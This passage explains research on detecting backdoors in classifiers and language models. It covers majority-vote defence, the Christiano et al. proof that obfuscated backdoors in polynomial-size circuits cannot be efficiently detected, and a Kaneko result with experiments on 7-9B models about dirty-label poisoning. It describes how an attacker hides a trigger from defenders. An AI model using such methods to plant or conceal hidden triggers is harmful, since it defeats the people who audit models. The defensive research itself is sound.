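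The earlier result for a defender with unlimited computing power implies that the defender can become almost certain of winning if, and only if, ε, the share of answers the attacker may change, shrinks faster than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender collects the suspect classifier's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that the sample will probably contain no altered answers. The defender uses these answers to predict a normal classifier's answer on the input being checked, repeats this with new samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the suspect classifier's answer, the input is probably a trigger. For example, if the attacker may change one answer in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and each prediction is wrong at most about 0.5% of the time when the sample contains no altered answers.

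The prediction method in this proof takes far too long to run on large problems. If an efficient program can learn a class of classifiers from examples, it can replace that method and make efficient defence possible. Defence can also be easier than learning, and decision trees are an example. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a backdoor that affects few inputs requires an unusually long chain. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check the length of the chain.

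Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of polynomial-size circuits. This class contains every classifier whose computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and it includes practical neural networks. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

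The attacker starts with a classifier whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker then changes the program to give the opposite answer on the trigger alone, and scrambles the program to hide the change. Even when given the whole program and the trigger, no efficient defender can recognise the trigger noticeably better than by tossing a coin. A defender with the original key could find the trigger easily, so information about how a model was made can matter more than access to the finished model.

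### Why poisoned data cannot hide a rule this well

In both studies the attacker does more than poison data. The company in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* edits the model or picks the random numbers, and the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game writes the altered classifier. Someone who only contributes labelled photographs can't do any of these things. The researchers also consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their scrambled program.

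*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a proof that a dirty-label attack cannot plant a backdoor if the secret rule deciding which inputs count as triggered is too hard for any efficient program to learn. For the attack to succeed, the owner's training has to learn that rule from the poisoned examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could then run the same training procedure and recover the rule.

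Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input included a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy rule activated the backdoor when the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule activated it when a sum of all 16 numbers, multiplied by secret weights, left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models followed the easy rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both accuracies stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, although the models had memorized most of their training examples.

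The defender still has to obtain examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an incident after the model is in use. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear, and the defender used an existing program to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having true examples, but with ten, most runs did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples.

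The proof does not depend on the type of network, so it should apply to image classifiers. But it covers only rules that enter through the labels, with triggers that look the same in training and in use. It therefore excludes clean-label attacks that distort the training images to suit the trigger, and attacks like the one in which Chen and colleagues trained the network on a faint pattern and later presented a bolder one.
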